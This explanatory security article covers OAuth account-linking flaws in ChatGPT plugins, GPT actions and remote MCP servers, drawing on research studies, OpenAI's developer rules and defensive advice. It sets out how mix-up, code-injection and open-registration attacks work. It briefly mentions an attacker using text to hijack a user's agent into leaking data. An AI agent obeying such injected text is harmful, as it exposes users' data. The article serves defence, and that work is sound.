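Carmel wrote that his team had found a vulnerability in several GPTs made by outside developers. He promised to explain it in a second article and hinted that GPTs had not completely solved the problem. That second article seems never to have appeared. On Security Boulevard, which reposted his work, the next article listed after the ChatGPT post is about cross-site scripting, a different type of web flaw. It is therefore unclear what the GPT flaw was and whether anyone fixed it.

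Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, reports that a researcher used a flaw in GPT actions to reach internal data about OpenAI's cloud servers, and potentially credentials for them. OpenAI later patched the flaw, which was unrelated to linking accounts.

OpenAI plans to retire GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026. OpenAI has reused the name "plugins" for the replacement, a different product that bundles instructions, files and connected apps. Actions do not transfer to the new plugins automatically, so developers have to set up their connections again under stricter rules.

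### What OpenAI asks of developers now

The new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and an application such as ChatGPT calls them. A remote MCP server, which runs on the internet rather than on the user's computer, does roughly the job that a ChatGPT plugin's server did.

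*Authentication*, OpenAI's guide for developers, includes several rules relevant to the flaws Salt Labs found. One is that developers must add the exact return address ChatGPT uses to the list of addresses their sign-in server accepts. This is close to the sentence Carmel had asked for, but the guide doesn't describe the attack that the check prevents.

ChatGPT also requires PKCE and won't work with a server unless it advertises S256, the form of PKCE in which the client first sends only a hash of its secret. ChatGPT can easily check this in the server's published settings, but a server can advertise PKCE and still accept logins without it.

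To guard against mix-up attacks, ChatGPT also records which sign-in server it is about to use and requires the server to return its identifier with the code. If the identifier doesn't match the recorded server, ChatGPT rejects the code. OpenAI's *Authentication* takes this rule from the MCP specification of 28 July 2026. A server that doesn't support the rule gets a return address specific to its connection.

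The guide comes closest to addressing PluginLab's mistake in its advice on users who connect several accounts. A developer can provide a tool that lets ChatGPT identify which profile a connection belongs to. The tool must determine the profile from the credentials sent with the request, without requiring the caller to supply a user ID or email address. The profile's ID must not contain an encoded email address. PluginLab's use of member IDs broke all of these rules, but they apply only to this optional tool, not to the step where a server issues codes. For that step, OpenAI strongly recommends an established identity provider over a home-made system.

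OpenAI leaves the final check to developers. Their servers must treat every access token as untrusted until they have confirmed who issued it, which server it is for, whether it has expired and what it permits.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI also started a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of some harms that don't count as ordinary security flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists "Agentic Risks including MCP" among them. For example, an attacker might use text to take control of a user's agent and make it leak data, which qualifies if the attack works at least half the time. Flaws that give someone access to data beyond their permissions go to the older Security Bug Bounty, so a new version of the ChatGPT flaw would probably go there. The announcement doesn't list flaws in other companies' servers, which the 2023 program excluded, and it requires anyone testing MCP to obey those companies' terms of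 service.

### When the state check passes and the attack still works

Luo and colleagues, who described the "role reversal" in OAuth, tested 18 platforms that let outsiders publish apps. Six were office automation tools, six were voice assistants, four were smart-home systems and two were language-model services with plugins. Sixteen were vulnerable to one of two attacks. The totals don't show whether ChatGPT was among them.

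Eleven platforms let an attacker steal a victim's authorization code through a form of mix-up attack. When the victim starts to link a malicious app, that app redirects the browser to an honest app's sign-in page, along with the state value from the malicious app's own linking process. These platforms identified the app by that value alone, so they sent the honest app's code to the attacker's server.

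On the other five, an attacker could insert an authorization code he had obtained for his own account at the honest app. When the victim starts to link the malicious app, that app's server sends the victim's browser to the platform's callback page for the honest app, carrying the attacker's code. A platform that identifies apps only by their callback address then links the victim to the attacker's account. As in the attack on ChatGPT, the victim's account ends up holding someone else's credentials. But here even checking a random state value tied to the victim's browser session would not have stopped the attack, because the victim really had started linking an app.

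Nine of the platforms were vulnerable to a one-click attack. The worst case was Microsoft Power Automate, which connects office software and other services. Clicking a link could expose a victim's Outlook emails, and the flaw was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

Luo and colleagues propose that the platform verify that the same app starts and finishes the linking. The platform gives every app its own callback address and, when linking begins, records the app's ID in the state value or the user's session. When a code arrives, the platform checks whether the callback address and the recorded ID belong to the same app. In both attacks, one belongs to the malicious app and the other to the honest one, so the platform refuses the code.

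PKCE is not enough because the malicious app takes part in the login and can pass on the value that PKCE relies on. To steal a code, the attacker puts the PKCE value from his own session into the victim's request, as he could have done in the Kesem AI attack. To insert a code, he reads the PKCE value from the victim's request and uses it when he asks the honest app for his own code. In both cases, the secret matches and the exchange succeeds.

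Luo and colleagues reported the problem to all 16 platforms, of which 11 confirmed it and nine patched it. Six of the patches were robust. The other three added a consent screen, which is weaker because it relies on users noticing that something is wrong.

They also doubt that platforms can rely on the identifier check that OpenAI now uses, because most sign-in servers don't publish the information it needs, and two apps can share a sign-in server and therefore an identifier. OpenAI addresses the first problem by using separate return addresses for servers without the check. The second problem partly remains, because the check couldn't distinguish two MCP servers that share a sign-in server. OpenAI does ask sign-in servers to mark each token with the MCP server it is for, which should stop one server from using the other's token, but only if developers check the mark.

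The IETF's advice may change too. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a December 2025 working-group draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, extends it to threats discovered since the earlier documents. Two of the platform study's researchers co-wrote the draft.

### How well do MCP servers protect accounts?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the public internet for MCP servers and found 7,973 that were live. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the problem is probably less serious than that figure suggests. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers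 and addresses.

Another 2,428 servers used OAuth. The team tested 119 of these in detail, with Microsoft's VS Code Copilot as the AI application, and confirmed at least one flaw in every one. Two of Salt's three flaws have a counterpart in the results:

| Flaw found by Salt Labs | Nearest flaw in the MCP study | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable state (ChatGPT) | Missing, fixed or predictable state | 3 |
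| Unchecked return address (Charts by Kesem AI) | Return address not strictly checked | 28 |
| A code for any member ID (PluginLab) | No matching category | Not measured |

In Salt's case, the weak state value came from ChatGPT, the application that receives the code. Zhou and colleagues used only one such application, so little can be inferred about the others from their low figure for state. The three failures may well come from servers that create their own state values when they connect to another service, such as GitHub.

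The figure for return addresses is a closer match, because 15 of the 28 servers accepted an address on a completely different domain, the same flaw as in Kesem AI. The other 13 had smaller flaws, such as accepting a nonexistent path on the correct domain.

#### Registering the attacker's address

The most common flaw, found on 114 of the 119 servers, lets an attacker achieve much the same result as the Kesem AI attack by a different method. A ChatGPT plugin had only one client, but an MCP server may have to serve dozens of desktop programs, coding tools and online agents that its developer has never heard of. Many servers therefore support dynamic client registration, in which a program registers automatically, supplies its return address and receives a client ID.

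The 114 servers let anyone register any return address. An attacker could register his own, get a genuine client ID, and send a victim a sign-in link containing both. If the victim approved, the server sent the authorization code to the attacker. Checking for an exact match with the registered return address doesn't help, because the attacker's address is the registered one. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker created the link and knows the secret behind it. On one server, which gave AI coding tools access to software error reports, the attacker could have exchanged the code for a token and taken over the victim's session.

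Open registration is partly deliberate, and a server that must accept unknown programs can't refuse every unfamiliar return address. This makes the approval page more important, because it is the victim's last chance to see where the authorization code is going. The page did not show the return address on 72 of the 119 servers.

Another method identifies a client by the web address of a document that the client publishes, which lists its return addresses. This has been the preferred method in the MCP specification since November 2025, and OpenAI prefers it too. An attacker could publish such a document on his own site but not on ChatGPT's. For this to protect users, the approval page would still have to show the domain, and users would have to read it.

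#### An older weakness in nested links

Like AskTheCode, 81 of the 119 MCP servers stood between an AI application and another service. Such a server has to keep track of where to send the user after the second login. Forty of them stored that information in the state value, which passes through the user's browser. Seven of those accepted a state value in which the researchers had changed the return address. On one of the seven, a server for managing databases, an attacker could have altered a login link so that the server forwarded the victim's code to the attacker.

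Eighty-one servers also accepted a login without PKCE or with its weaker form, in which the client sends the secret itself at the start. Anyone who intercepts a code from such a login may be able to use it.

#### Who was left out of the sample

The 119 servers are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues chose servers that supported dynamic registration because they could test these without arranging access to each one by hand. Only 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised dynamic registration, so the finding about 114 servers can't be extended to MCP as a whole. The team also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected, and its search could not find servers on private networks. The paper reports 325 confirmed flaws, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

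The missing category matters most for finding PluginLab's flaw. A tester would log in as one user, request a code for a second test user and check whether the server issued it. None of the study's nine tests does this. Yan and colleagues found broken access control in one in six ChatGPT plugins, which suggests that such mistakes were not rare in 2024, but there is no comparable figure for MCP.

### Companies that store credentials for many agents

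A growing number of companies now do for AI agents what PluginLab did for plugins. *Back to the Future* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes services that link users' accounts and store the tokens so that an agent's developer doesn't have to. The agent holds only a reference number for each connection.

This spares inexperienced developers the hardest part of OAuth, but it divides the client's job between two companies, and the OAuth standard doesn't cover how they should coordinate. Each service has invented its own method, and old web attacks have returned as a result. In session fixation, for example, the attacker starts linking an account and gets the victim to finish, so the victim's token ends up in the attacker's connection. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking*, a later study by Luo, Wang and colleagues,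 found 40 vendors vulnerable to this kind of attack. Eight of the token-storing services also had weaknesses in how they isolated customers from one another.

A company that stores many tokens is also a valuable target for thieves. In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, to get into Drift customers' systems. SaaS Tool Scout's blog post *How 700 Enterprises Got Breached Through Apps Their Teams Forgot They Authorized* (2026) reports that more than 700 organisations were breached with stolen tokens that month. Unlike the attacks Salt Labs described, this theft did not depend on a mistake in linking, because customers had granted the stolen tokens properly.

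### What each party can do about it

Platforms such as ChatGPT should first check that the same app started and finished the linking. They should also test the servers they connect to, not just read their settings. A platform could send each new server one login request with the wrong return address and another without PKCE, and reject any server that accepted either. The evidence from the 119 MCP servers suggests that many would fail.

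Framework makers have the most influence over safe defaults. A single mistake by PluginLab exposed dozens of plugins, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that open registration is common because ready-made OAuth software includes it and developers leave it on. A framework could, by default, restrict registration, require PKCE and show the return address on the approval page. Its makers should also test whether one logged-in user can get a code for another user's account, which would have caught the PluginLab flaw.

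A developer who uses a good framework or identity provider still has some checks to make. The server must take the user's identity from the login session, which PluginLab's server didn't do. It must also compare the full return address, which Kesem AI's server didn't do. If the server passes users on to another service, it should keep the final return address in its own records and put only a random reference in the state value. That would have prevented the attack on the seven servers that trusted an altered state value.

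Organisations can't repair these servers, but they can limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen code or token. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes a setup where an administrator must add a custom MCP app before employees can use it, and each employee then links their own account. The organisation can therefore refuse apps that ask for more access than they need. It should also keep a list of the outside companies that hold its tokens and withdraw permissions it no longer uses, such as a forgotten AskTheCode account's access to GitHub.
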